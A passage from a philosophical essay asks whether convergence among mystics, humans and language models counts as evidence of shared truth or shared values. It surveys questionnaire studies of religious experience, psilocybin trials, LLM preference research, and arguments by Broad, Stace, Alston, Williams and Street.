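Taves and her colleagues tried to write questions that assume less. Their inventory covers experiences that stand out to the people who have them, and it separates the features of an experience from the person's appraisal of it. Older questionnaires often combined the two. One includes the statement "I feel God's presence", and another includes a question about sensing an "evil presence". Taves and her colleagues ask only whether people have sensed what "seemed to be non-ordinary forces or entities".

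Anyone who says yes then answers questions about the circumstances of the experience and how they appraise it. Were they dreaming, ill or using drugs? How much did the experience affect their life, and was the effect good or bad? Was it religious or spiritual? Could science explain it? Why did it happen to them, and did a god or some other spirit cause it? A nun and a psychiatric patient could both say yes and then differ on every later question.

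Taves and colleagues also checked whether people understood the questions. They recruited 1,080 English-speaking Americans and 1,144 Hindi-speaking Indians online. For each question, participants gave an answer, explained in their own words what the question meant, and described the experience they had in mind. People who had never had such an experience made up an example. At least two researchers then judged whether each person had understood. The team rewrote unclear questions and tried them again in small batches until about 20 people in each country had seen the final version. A question stayed in the inventory only if at least 85 per cent of participants in each country understood it.

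The team kept 38 of the 60 questions about experiences. Americans and Indians both understood questions about joy, peace, awe and fear, about leaving the body, and about feeling small beside something vast. But the team had to drop four questions adapted from scales of mysticism and ego dissolution, which concerned unity, becoming part of a greater whole, everything disappearing from the mind, and feeling that one no longer existed. The team tried four versions of the question about unity in the United States and seven in India, but people still described many different things. The last two questions mostly left people confused or guessing.

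A question about having another self in one's body also failed, mainly among the people who said yes. Six of the 45 people said they had had the experience, but most of them described something like the voice of conscience or being undecided. Those who said no generally understood the question, and many gave spirit possession as an example. Counting only the yes answers would have overstated how many people had had the experience.

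These failures seriously weaken the questionnaire evidence. Even the orderly patterns in answers to Hood's scale are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of its statements nearly repeat each other. Someone who agrees that an experience "cannot be expressed in words" will probably also agree that it was "incapable of being expressed in words", whatever the experience was. Such statements will form a factor in any country where people answer consistently.

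Mystics may still have an experience in common. Taves and colleagues suggest that it may be too rare for a general survey to detect, or too subtle for everyday language. Musicians, similarly, can recognise a minor third, which most people couldn't explain. This argument supports the idea that contemplatives share an experience better than it supports Hood's scale, because many of the people who filled in the scale had no contemplative training either. The problem affects the study of 139 Chinese monks and nuns less, because the researchers interviewed them.

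Fortes, Tavares and colleagues (2026) extended the work on appraisals in a Brazilian study, *Making sense of the extraordinary*. They first tested the follow-up questions on 160 Brazilians, kept all the original appraisals with small changes, and added nine categories, including where an experience happened, how long it lasted, the person's age when it first occurred, and how family and friends judged it. They then surveyed 5,117 people, each of whom reported on one of 38 experiences. About 20 per cent said the immediate effect was negative and 25 per cent reported some suffering or discomfort, but 51 per cent thought the experience had been good for their lives in the long run. The survey would have missed the suffering if it had defined such experiences as positive, and much of the benefit if it had been designed to find symptoms.

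For most of the appraisals, the answers clustered around one typical value rather than several. Fortes and colleagues take this as a sign that people use the same beliefs to interpret very different experiences. That is plausible, but everyone in the survey lived in Brazil, so the beliefs may be particular to Brazil. Everyone also chose from the same list of answers, whether they reported despair or leaving their body, which would make their interpretations look more alike than if they had written freely. The inventory reduces the framing in the first question, but no questionnaire can remove framing from every question.

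### What people expect to feel

People may also report an experience because somebody has told them to expect it. Mosurinjohn and colleagues suggest that this happened to many of Aldous Huxley's readers, and perhaps to Huxley himself, who already believed in a universal mysticism when he took mescaline.

Jay Olson and colleagues tested how strongly expectation alone can produce psychedelic effects in *Tripping on Nothing* (2020). They told 33 students that they would receive a drug similar to psilocybin, but gave all of them a placebo. The students spent four hours in a room with paintings, coloured lights and music, alongside actors who pretended to feel the drug. Afterwards, 61 per cent said they had felt some effect. Several said they had seen the paintings move, and one described a second "wave" after the first had worn off. A few gave answers typical of a moderate or high dose of psilocybin,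 although many reported no change.

Expectation can therefore produce some of the effects for some people, especially if others seem to be having them, but it does not seem to be enough for a full mystical experience. In the Good Friday Experiment of the early 1960s, Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin or a placebo to devout Christian divinity students before a chapel service on one of the holiest days of their year. Using a questionnaire based on Stace, he counted complete mystical experiences in four of the ten who took psilocybin and in none of the placebo group.

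The students probably soon worked out who had received the drug, so the placebo group may have stopped expecting anything. Even so, expectation alone can't easily explain the difference between the groups. Much of the experience's intensity seems to have come from the drug, and at least part of its meaning from religion. Years later, some who had taken psilocybin wrote that it had deepened their sense of the meaning of Christ, which we would not expect from Hindus who took it at a temple festival.

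Testing whether psilocybin reveals the same thing to people of different faiths requires participants from different faiths. In 2025 Roland Griffiths and colleagues published a study of 29 clergy, mostly Christian but also Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist, who had never taken a psychedelic. The researchers offered 13 of them two psilocybin sessions straight away and made the other 16 wait six months. Those who had taken the drug reported greater improvements in their religious practice and their work as religious leaders than those still waiting. Sixteen months after the second session, 96 per cent of the 24 who answered ranked a psilocybin experience among the five most spiritually significant of their lives, and 92 per cent ranked one among the five most sacred, though 46 per cent also ranked one among the five most psychologically challenging.

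The agreement is impressive, but it is only agreement that the experience was sacred and important. A rabbi and a priest could agree on that after very different experiences. Shared expectations may also have contributed. The clergy had volunteered to take a drug that many people associate with mystical experience, and they went through similar preparation. Those on the waiting list knew they had not yet taken the drug.

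According to a 2024 article in *The New York Times*, Matthew Johnson, a colleague of Griffiths at Johns Hopkins, complained to the university that Griffiths ran his psychedelic research more like a "new-age" retreat centre than a laboratory, and steered volunteers towards spiritual interpretations. If he was right, clergy of every faith were hearing the same suggestions. Comparing them with clergy who took the drug in a plain hospital room, with guides who avoided religious language, would show how much the suggestions mattered. Until someone does this, the study is only weak evidence that clergy of different faiths experience the same thing on psilocybin, though it is good evidence that the drug can move them deeply.

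### The preferences of language models

Researchers can test the convergence claim more directly with language models, because they can give thousands of identical questions to models of different ability. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes and made them choose the one they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving money to changes in the lives of people and animals.

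They assumed that a model assigns each outcome an average value, called its utility, with some random variation. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average values μₓ and μᵧ, and the variation has standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the probability that the model prefers *x* is:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. For example, if *x* is worth one unit more on average and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers found the values that best predicted each model's choices, then compared the lists.

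Models that did better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, had more consistent preferences. A weak model might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the largest models did this with fewer than 1 per cent of triples. The more capable models' preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suspect that overlapping training text causes it.

Training text aside, the method could make preferences seem to converge when they do not. Suppose two models' real preferences have a correlation of 0.8 whatever the models' size, where 1 is perfect agreement. If half the variation in each small model's measured preferences is noise, their measured correlation will be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If only 5 per cent of the variation is noise in each large model, the measured correlation will be 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The large models would seem to have converged,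 though only the measurement had improved. These numbers are invented, but larger models do answer more consistently, so this effect probably explains some of the reported trend.

Two agents can also score as highly similar and still disagree on the questions that matter. Suppose both value the end of a plague at 10 and the start of a war at −10. One values a project to reduce suffering at 2 and a project to increase flourishing at −2, perhaps because the second would take money from the first. The other agent reverses those two values. The cosine similarity of their values, a measure like the one Mazeika and colleagues used, is (100 + 100 − 4 − 4) ÷ 208, or about 0.92. That is a high score, but the agents would disagree every time they had to choose between the two projects.

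The clearest dispute over wording concerns another result from the same research. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell revisited this kind of comparison but let the model say it had no preference, which it usually did. Forcing a choice had made slight leanings look like a firm ranking of nationalities. They also found that small changes in how they presented questions could greatly change the cultural values models seemed to hold.

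Mazeika and colleagues gave the models each pair of options in both orders, so that a model which always picked the first option would count as indifferent, and they obtained similar preferences after changing the language and the labels. Those checks are useful, but the models still had to choose in all of them. Paul Röttger and colleagues had already shown in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models' answers to a well-known political quiz changed depending on whether and how the researchers forced a choice, and changed again when the models could write freely.

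But wording does not explain everything. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Jared Moore and colleagues asked models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and found that the answers were fairly consistent when they rephrased or translated the questions. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This is a problem for anyone looking for convergence in models' answers, because agreement on uncontroversial topics would be the weakest evidence of it.

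Models are easier to test than mystics on this point. Researchers can ask any model the same question in twenty different ways, which nobody can do with Eckhart. Developers can also train a model differently and compare its answers, which is something like finding out what Eckhart would have reported after a different upbringing.

### Changing the constitution

A constitution, which is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model or include with its instructions, can also produce agreement. Suppose several models answer that a superintelligence should respect the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. His argument may have led them to that answer, or their constitutions may all recommend humility and cooperation, which would make it the obvious answer.

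One can test this by keeping the model and the questions the same and changing only the constitution. If a model defers to the cosmic host under one constitution and refuses under another, its answer comes more from the constitution than from the model. If it gives the same answer under both, the constitution is probably not the cause, but the model's earlier training could be, since new instructions do not erase what a model has already learned.

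*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) makes a comparison of this kind, although not about cosmic norms. It compares a model trained on a constitution written by Anthropic with one trained on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans. The second model showed less social bias, but the two expressed similar political views. This similarity is only weak evidence that a model's politics don't depend much on its constitution, because the two constitutions shared about half their ideas and neither was written to push the model towards a particular party. We would learn more from comparing models trained on constitutions that conflicted.

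## What agreement would show if it were real

If many minds still agreed about what matters after researchers had ruled out copying and shared framing, the agreement would be real. The minds might have detected the same truth, be built alike, or face the same practical problem. The explanation would affect what we should expect from a mind unlike any we have met.

### Three explanations

An echo sounder and a weighted line work on different principles, yet they give the same depth for a harbour because the harbour has that depth. People who stare at a red square and then look at a white wall see a greenish patch because human eyes adapt to red in much the same way. Villagers on the Amazon and the Mekong build houses on stilts because both rivers flood.

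The table shows which other minds we would have reason to expect to agree, depending on where the agreement came from.

| Source of the agreement | Built like us, different problems | Built differently, same problems | Built differently, different problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same truth | yes | yes | yes |
| A shared make-up | yes | no | no |
| A shared problem | no | yes | no |

The top row assumes that the other minds can detect the truth. If the truth is about values, they also have to care about it, or they will share beliefs about values without sharing the values. The widest version of the convergence claim covers the right-hand column, where only a shared truth gives us reason to expect agreement. Nearly all observed agreement is between humans with human problems, and we would expect it under any of the three explanations.

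The explanations can overlap. Two people agree that they saw lightning partly because they have similar eyes and partly because there was lightning. A mind's make-up also affects which problems it has. A mind that could restore itself from a backup would have less reason to fear death, so it might not need our rules about killing.

### Broad's argument from agreement

In *Religion, philosophy and psychical research*, Broad argues that mystics probably agree because they are in contact with something real. He finds a common core in reports from many periods and religions. Tradition can explain why a Catholic mystic sees the Virgin Mary and a Protestant does not, but not what both share with mystics elsewhere. Either mystics perceive an aspect of reality that other people miss, or they all suffer from the same delusion.

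Broad tests what agreement among mystics shows by comparing them with heavy drinkers, who also agree. Heavy drinkers of all races report seeing rats and snakes in their bedrooms. We don't believe them, because other people would see a real rat too, and it would eat food and excite the dog. Mystics make claims about the world as a whole, which ordinary observation rarely contradicts, though it does contradict their claim that time is unreal. This counts only slightly in their favour, because observation would rarely contradict such claims even if they were false.

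Trained microscopists agree about structures in cells that nobody else can see, and we believe them partly because we know how lenses work. Broad admits that we know nothing comparable about meditation. He adds that people who train in the same way would probably have similar experiences "whether these experiences were largely veridical or wholly delusive".

Broad also imagines a society of blind people, a few of whom gain sight. The others can't understand what the sighted few say about colour, but they can check what the few say about obstacles ahead, which gives them some reason to trust the few about colour too. Broad suggests that the founders of religions have passed a similar check by introducing ideals of conduct that other people came to recognise as good. He thinks this deserves "a certain amount of respect" but can't say how much. The comparison is weak because a wall stops anyone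 who walks into it, whereas people may recognise an ideal as good only because they are built like the person who proposed it.

Broad's conclusion depends on a general rule that we should trust what people seem to perceive unless we have a positive reason not to. We rely on this rule whenever we trust our eyes, so he thinks it would be inconsistent to drop it for mystics. He therefore provisionally accepts what they agree on.

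### The shared-brain reply

Stace defends the common core thesis, but he rejects the argument that agreement among mystics shows their experiences to be objective. People can also share illusions. Santonin, a drug once prescribed for intestinal worms, generally makes white things look yellow to people who take it, and anyone who pushes one eye to the side sees double. Stace argues that even if every human had exactly the same mystical experience, this alone would show only that something in human beings produces it.

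He does think agreement makes the reports more credible as descriptions of the experience. If thousands of people in different countries independently report an experience with no content, they are unlikely to have all misdescribed it. But human memories work in similar ways, so these people may all have forgotten the same faint thoughts.

Stace tests whether an experience is of something real by looking for order. A kettle of water that freezes on the fire is a dream kettle, because real kettles obey the laws of nature. An experience of empty unity has no parts that could obey a law or break one, so Stace concludes that it is neither objective nor subjective. Even Stace, the leading defender of a common core, therefore does not think agreement proves contact with an objective reality.

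The shared-brain reply does not prove that mystics are deluded. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, seeing a tree also involves brain activity, and that is no reason to doubt that the tree is there. Illness is also a poor explanation for mystical experience. Only 1 or 2 per cent of patients with the relevant kind of epilepsy have ecstatic experiences during seizures, and a study of medieval Christian mystics found no sign of major mental illness.

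But the reply holds even if the mystics were healthy, as long as healthy human brains would produce similar reports under similar conditions whether or not there was anything to perceive. If so, agreement among the reports is about as likely if mystics are in contact with reality as if they only share the same kind of brain, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1. Broad's rule about trusting experience would still apply, but it would apply to a single mystic's report whether or not others agreed.

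### Conflicting claims and Alston's defence

Mystics also contradict one another, for instance about whether the ultimate reality is a person and whether there are souls. These contradictions may be the kind of positive reason for doubt that Broad asks for. Suppose 1,000 mystics divide equally among four accounts, no two of which can both be true. Then at least 750 are wrong, and all of them may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that most mystics appear to be mistaken about the nature of what they met, even if they all met the same thing.

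Broad can reply that he trusts mystics only as far as they agree. This removes the contradictions but leaves him with a much vaguer claim, and somebody has to decide what they agree on. The philosopher Caroline Franks Davis concluded that all mystics really experience a loving presence with whom a person can have a relationship. Shankara argued that only the impersonal Brahman is real, so on Franks Davis's account he misunderstood his own experience. An Advaitin could just as easily say that Teresa of Avila met Brahman and mistook it for a person.

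William Alston's 1991 defence of mystics does not require different religions to agree. It starts from what he calls a doxastic practice, a socially established way of forming and checking beliefs, such as relying on our senses. We can't show that our senses are reliable without using them at some point, but it is reasonable to keep relying on them unless we find good reason to think them unreliable. Alston argues that Christians who base beliefs about God on their experiences are in the same position, and that they can check those beliefs against scripture, church doctrine and what earlier mystics learned.

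Some critics object that it can be reasonable to engage in a practice even when it isn't reasonable to believe the practice is reliable. A lost walker with only one map may do best to follow it, but having no other map is not evidence that this one is accurate.

Alston accepted that the existence of other religions weakens the case for each. But he thought that if nobody can show on neutral grounds which religion's practice is the most reliable, believers may reasonably keep to the one that already guides their lives. This argument defends Buddhists and Christians equally well, so it shows at most that people with conflicting beliefs can all be reasonable. Alston was writing about religion, but a society of paperclip makers with well-established ways of judging what matters could defend its values in a similar way. If that defence succeeded, advanced minds could reasonably disagree forever.

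### Williams on moral convergence

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams also argues that what agreement shows depends on what explains it. When scientists converge on an answer, we can hope that part of the best explanation is that the answer represents how things are. Williams thinks humans might well converge in ethics too, but not because their answer represents how things are.

Williams uses "how things are" to mean how they are independently of any particular point of view. He calls a description of the world in those terms the "absolute conception", and thinks that any competent investigators might arrive at it, even if very different from us. Physicists' descriptions of mass and charge are plausibly part of it. "Green" would not be, because a species with different eyes might have no use for the word. Williams's view allows that statements outside the absolute conception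 can be true, and we still know that grass is green. But human agreement about green depends on human eyes as well as on grass.

Williams expects some moral beliefs to survive any amount of reflection, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill somebody, but he thinks they are too few and too vague to amount to a body of ethical knowledge. He thinks ethics could also be objective if human interests or practical reason led to one definite outlook, but he does not think anyone has shown that they do. If human interests did lead to one outlook, we would have good reason to expect humans to converge, but not minds with other interests.

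Williams's test is the right one if we want to use agreement to show that moral beliefs are true, because their truth would then have to explain why people hold them. If we only want to predict what an AI will value, we need a cause of the agreement that would also affect the AI, whether or not that cause has anything to do with truth.

Moral realists can reply that moral facts do explain some agreement. Nicholas Sturgeon's "Moral Explanations" (1985) defends this view against a related argument by Gilbert Harman. Slavery is ancient, but widespread opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the English- and French-speaking parts of North America. One explanation is that slavery in the British and French colonies, and later in the United States, was much worse than earlier slavery or slavery in Latin America. If so, people came to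 agree that slavery was wrong partly because of how bad it was.

Historians have disputed the comparison with Latin America. A critic can also explain opposition to slavery without the word "worse", by citing only the whippings, the broken families and people's tendency to object to such things. Sturgeon could answer that the whippings and broken families are what made slavery bad, so citing them does not replace the moral explanation. That seems right, but both explanations depend on people objecting to suffering. A mind that did not care about suffering could learn every fact about the plantations without becoming an abolitionist.

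Another reply concerns words such as "cruel", which describe an action and condemn it at once. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam explains an argument by Iris Murdoch and John McDowell that nobody can separate the description from the evaluation. An outsider who had studied how we use "cruel", without sharing our concerns even in imagination, could predict that we would apply it to torture, but would be baffled when we called an apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty. People who share the concept often agree about new cases, and they judge by the facts of each case.

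Williams accepts much of this. He even allows that people in an unreflective traditional society could have ethical knowledge when they carefully apply concepts of this kind. But their agreement depends on having the concept. Chess players agree about whether a position is checkmate, and they are right because of the position, but this gives us no reason to expect Martians to play chess. To defend the convergence claim, a realist has to show that other minds would need a concept like cruelty.

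### Street's debunking argument

Other realists hold that moral truths don't cause anything, so they need another explanation of how human beliefs came to match them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that they have no satisfactory one. Street starts from the enormous influence of natural selection on human values. People in very different societies think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay kindness. A creature that saw danger as a reason to jump off a cliff, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also tend to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them. Street admits that the details of this history are speculative but thinks the outline is secure enough to support the argument.

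If moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes, a realist has to explain how these evolved values relate to them. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be correct, and Street compares relying on them to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The other option is that our ancestors survived because they could grasp moral truths, which Street rejects as a poor scientific explanation. Accurate eyesight helped our ancestors survive because misjudging where a cliff was could kill them. But ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not children's lives had any value independent of what people thought.

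Street accepts that rational reflection has also shaped our values. But when we reflect, we have to judge some of our values by others, and natural selection influenced those too. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of the creatures who value it.

If this is right, humans agree because of their make-up and the problems their ancestors faced. We should expect another mind to agree with us only if something similar shaped it. Darwin gave an example in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

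Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, then evolution has made many of our values roughly correct, since it led us to value pleasure and to enjoy many of the things we seek. If not, many of our values are mistaken, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune argues that Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists in either case.

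This is a clever defence of the possibility that our moral beliefs are true, but it does not make human agreement evidence that they are. Evolution would have led us to think pain is bad whether or not it is, so the fact that nearly everyone thinks so is not evidence that it is. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) goes further and argues that our moral attitudes may track moral facts and that the three main objections to this view fail. If our attitudes do track moral facts, human agreement is some evidence of moral truth, but we would still need a reason to think that minds with a different history could track the same facts.

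### Where the analogy fails

The most obvious difference between the two disputes is that other people can check the arguments for a moral view but can't inspect a mystic's experience in the same way. If someone says that we may eat pigs because pigs can't do algebra, a critic can point out that babies can't either. Anyone can see that the argument needs revising, whatever they feel about pigs.

The difference is smaller than it looks, though. Stace notes that mystics give instructions, and that perhaps anyone who followed them long enough could have the experience. Teresa of Avila also used partly public tests to tell whether an experience came from God: its effects on the person's conduct, how vividly the person remembered it, whether it agreed with scripture, and whether church superiors confirmed it. But if mystics reject every experience that contradicts scripture, the remaining reports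 will agree with scripture whatever caused them.

Moral arguments rest on premises that we cannot settle by checking the reasoning. For example, the usual explanation of why agony is bad appeals to what it feels like, which is as private as a mystical experience.

Ineffability also causes less trouble in ethics than in mysticism. An experience completely beyond words could not be evidence for any particular doctrine, although classical mystics usually meant only that words leave something out. People who think slavery is wrong can normally say why, but a superintelligence might have moral reasons that no human could follow. We would then be like the blind people in Broad's story, and might ask whether it had been right about things we could check. However, the sighted people in the story see obstacles and colours with the same eyes, whereas a mind that predicts the weather perfectly may not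 have used the same ability to choose its values.

The largest difference between the two cases is that we already have reports from mystics but none from a superintelligence. People will also design many of the minds that the convergence claim covers, so what those minds value will depend partly on decisions nobody has made yet.

Doubts about whether mystics remember and describe their experiences accurately therefore have little bearing on moral convergence, at least where minds give reasons we can follow and we can observe what they do. The shared-brain reply still applies. If a shared brain fully explains why mystics agree, their agreement is no evidence that they met God. But people would still oppose cruelty even if human nature explained why, and we could expect other humans to do the same, though we couldn't extend that prediction to minds without that nature.

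The argument from conflicting claims also applies to values, but only if there is one moral truth. Minds with incompatible final values then can't all be right, just as mystics with incompatible accounts of God can't. If there is no such truth, none of the minds has to be mistaken, but they still have not converged.

Broad's rule about trusting experience is the hardest part of the dispute over mystical experience to apply to values. If someone seems to see a lake, we have some reason to think that the lake is there and that other observers would see it too, but someone's desire to swim gives us no such reason to think that everyone else will want to. The rule could apply to values only if valuing something were a way of perceiving it, and moral realists and their critics disagree about whether it is.

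## What evidence would tell real convergence from its imitations

Researchers can find out what an agreement about values depends on, even though philosophers may never settle whether valuing is a way of perceiving. If two thermometers give the same reading only because they hang over the same radiator, moving one will make the readings differ. Similarly, researchers can change one thing about minds that agree, such as the texts they learned from, and see whether the minds still agree.

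The table compares the three explanations of real agreement with two others, a common source and shared framing. For each of the five, it shows what we should expect to see if that explanation alone is correct. We assume that minds which detect a moral truth also care about it.

| Observation | Same truth | Shared make-up | Shared problem | Common source | Shared framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
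| Minds that learned from unrelated sources agree | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Minds built in different ways agree | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Minds with different practical problems agree | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The agreement survives new questions and wording | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minds reach the same conclusion against their training | yes | perhaps | perhaps | no | perhaps |

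Changing one thing at a time isn't enough, because an agreement with two causes can survive the loss of either. Suppose two models condemn lying partly because they were trained on the same books and partly because the question hints at the answer. They may still agree if researchers only reword the question or only change the books. Researchers would have to do both at once to end the agreement.

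Researchers can also test whether minds agree more as they reflect or become more capable. The convergence claim predicts that they will, so if they don't, that is evidence against the claim. If they do, that doesn't show where the agreement comes from, because all five explanations are compatible with growing agreement.

### Models trained on old books

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a language model called Talkie on English text published before 1931 instead of the web text that modern models share. Other teams have built similar models, some with cutoff dates in the nineteenth century.

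A test of convergence would need several families of language models, each trained on texts that had little contact with the others. Researchers would ask every family about moral questions on which the texts disagree, then repeat the test with larger models. If the families' answers became more alike as the models became more capable, that would be evidence for convergence. If the larger models only reproduced the views in their own texts more accurately, that would be evidence against it.

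*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared one pair of models, Talkie and GPT-5.5, by having them complete sentences on twelve subjects from old opinion polls, including contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie wrote, for instance, that interracial marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences prevent harmony.

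Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, so the models may disagree much less about morality in general. GPT-5.5 also often avoided taking a side, and the researchers made it choose one. The convergence claim doesn't predict that a small model of 1930s opinion will agree with a modern one, so the result doesn't refute it. But the result does show how strongly a model's moral views can depend on its texts and training, and researchers can measure the gap again when Talkie has more capable successors.

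Levine and colleagues mention the question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A moral version of this test would be whether a stronger Talkie would come to accept marriage between races without reading anything written after 1930. That test would be less clear, because the American writer Lydia Maria Child had attacked a ban on such marriages in 1833, so the model would only be choosing a side in an old argument.

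Talkie is also less isolated from the modern world than its cutoff suggests. Some later text got past the filters, so Talkie has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate its answers during post-training, and then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. If Talkie and Claude gave the same answer to a moral question, Claude's role in the training might be the reason. Differences between their answers are easier to trust, because training with modern models should make Talkie's answers more modern.

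*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) avoided this problem by taking every example answer for the model's post-training from documents written before the cutoff. It also checked for leaks by measuring how well the model predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The model did worse on events after the cutoff, while a modern model did about equally well across the whole period. But this method is better at catching leaked facts than leaked attitudes. The writer of a modern introduction to a Victorian novel might criticize how the characters treat their servants without mentioning any historical event.

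English books from 1913 and 1930 also belong to much the same tradition. A model of Classical Chinese, like the one in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), would make a better second lineage, although the paper presents it as a tool for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs, not values. Even these two traditions had some contact. Jesuits were helping to translate European books into Chinese by the early seventeenth century, and English readers had translations of Confucius long before 1930.

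We can use models of this kind to test whether agreement depends on a particular body of text. We learn less from them about the people of the time because, as Yakura and colleagues note, the surviving texts over-represent those who could write and publish. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. When Talkie's output condemns something, we learn what its training texts tend to condemn, but not what a housemaid in 1930 thought of it.

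Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size and training, which may explain part of the gap between them. Levine and colleagues have built a "modern twin" of Talkie, which has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on text from the modern web. Asking Talkie and its twin the twelve questions would show how much of the gap comes from the training texts.

### Different values at the start

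A more direct test would be to train models to hold different values, let each reflect without contact with the others, and measure whether their values become more alike. If the convergence claim is true, they should, at least among minds that reflect well. If the values stayed as far apart or moved further apart, that would count against the claim.

Two agents' ratings can move closer together while their rankings stay opposed. Suppose two agents rate two goods from 0 to 10. One gives them 9 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 9, so the distance between the agents is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. After reflection, the first gives 6 and 4 and the second gives 4 and 6. The distance has fallen by three-quarters, to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, but they still disagree whenever they have to choose between the goods. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports something similar in people who had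 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The strength of their values later varied less from person to person, but there was no evidence that they had moved towards a common ranking.

People's views can also converge for reasons other than insight. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a small classroom study of 20 people who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The gap between the average views of those with and without job-hunting experience fell by 77 per cent, from 2.592 before they read about the subject to 0.599 after they had read about it and discussed it. They may have persuaded one another with good arguments, or they may have given way to avoid a quarrel. Either would narrow the gap, so the minds in a convergence test should reflect separately.

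In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters with different starting values, based on an international survey, and held repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, values drifted in 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4 per cent of those played by a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. Many moderate characters moved towards traditional values and a concern with survival, but the characters did not all end up in one region. This is only weak evidence against convergence, because the models were playing parts, and playing a part does not require reflecting on its values.

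Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave models more freedom to change by letting six of them repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and decide when to stop. Across 54 runs, all six kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity.

This apparent convergence may reflect values the six models shared from the start. Every run began with an empty prompt and a model already trained as an assistant. *Value Drifts* (2025), which followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training, found that their values generally came from the stage in which they learned to imitate example answers. The six models had less in common when Stroganov told them to make themselves happier. The Claude models then wrote mostly about curiosity, honesty and clarity, while GPT-4o and Grok-4 wrote more about contentment and play.

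A model can also rewrite an answer without reflecting on it. In Stroganov's blind comparisons of answers before and after 20 revisions by GPT-4o, the judge never consistently preferred either version. Settling on an answer doesn't show that the answer is good, either. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports that models that kept refining their reasoning changed it less and less, even when their answers were wrong.

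Reasoning may not bring a model's behavior closer to its stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measured the distance between models' stated values and their responses, and found it slightly larger when the models reasoned step by step (0.1785) than when they did not (0.1685). Researchers should therefore measure choices as well as statements of principle.

A convergence test also needs several judges with different values to decide which answers are better. If every model had the same judge, that judge could produce the convergence. In the experiment in *Value Dynamics*, a judge repeatedly chose which of a model's own answers the model would train on next. The variety of the first answers and the judge's preferences together predicted where the model's values would end up.

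Even after careful reflection, minds might remain divided into several camps. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models readily move towards moral views near their own but hardly at all towards distant ones. This pattern did not hold for factual questions. Suppose four minds hold views at 1, 2, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and each moves to the average of all the views within two points of its own. They end up at 1.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 6.5. The average distance between pairs falls from 3.67 to 3.33, but the averages of the two camps are still five points apart. However, newer models tended to accept a wider range of views, and if the range became wide enough, the camps would merge.

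Smith expects a wish for coherence to help rational minds agree. Yet *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models with self-contradictory identities could prefer to keep them even when offered coherent ones. This preference was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker preference in these models fits Smith's view better, because Smith's prediction is about fully rational agents.

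### More capability from the same texts

If capability leads minds to the truth, larger models should agree more than smaller ones even when their training texts give them no extra information. Researchers could test this by training a small and a large model on one body of text, and another small and large model on a second. If the convergence claim is right, the two large models will be closer to each other than the two small ones are. Existing studies compare models of different sizes but do not hold the training data fixed.

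Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of language models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models were closer to the average human preferences and varied less. The distance *D* from those preferences fell with a model's size *S* roughly as follows:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 per cent closer to the human average. At that rate, cutting the distance by 90 per cent would take a model ten billion times as large.

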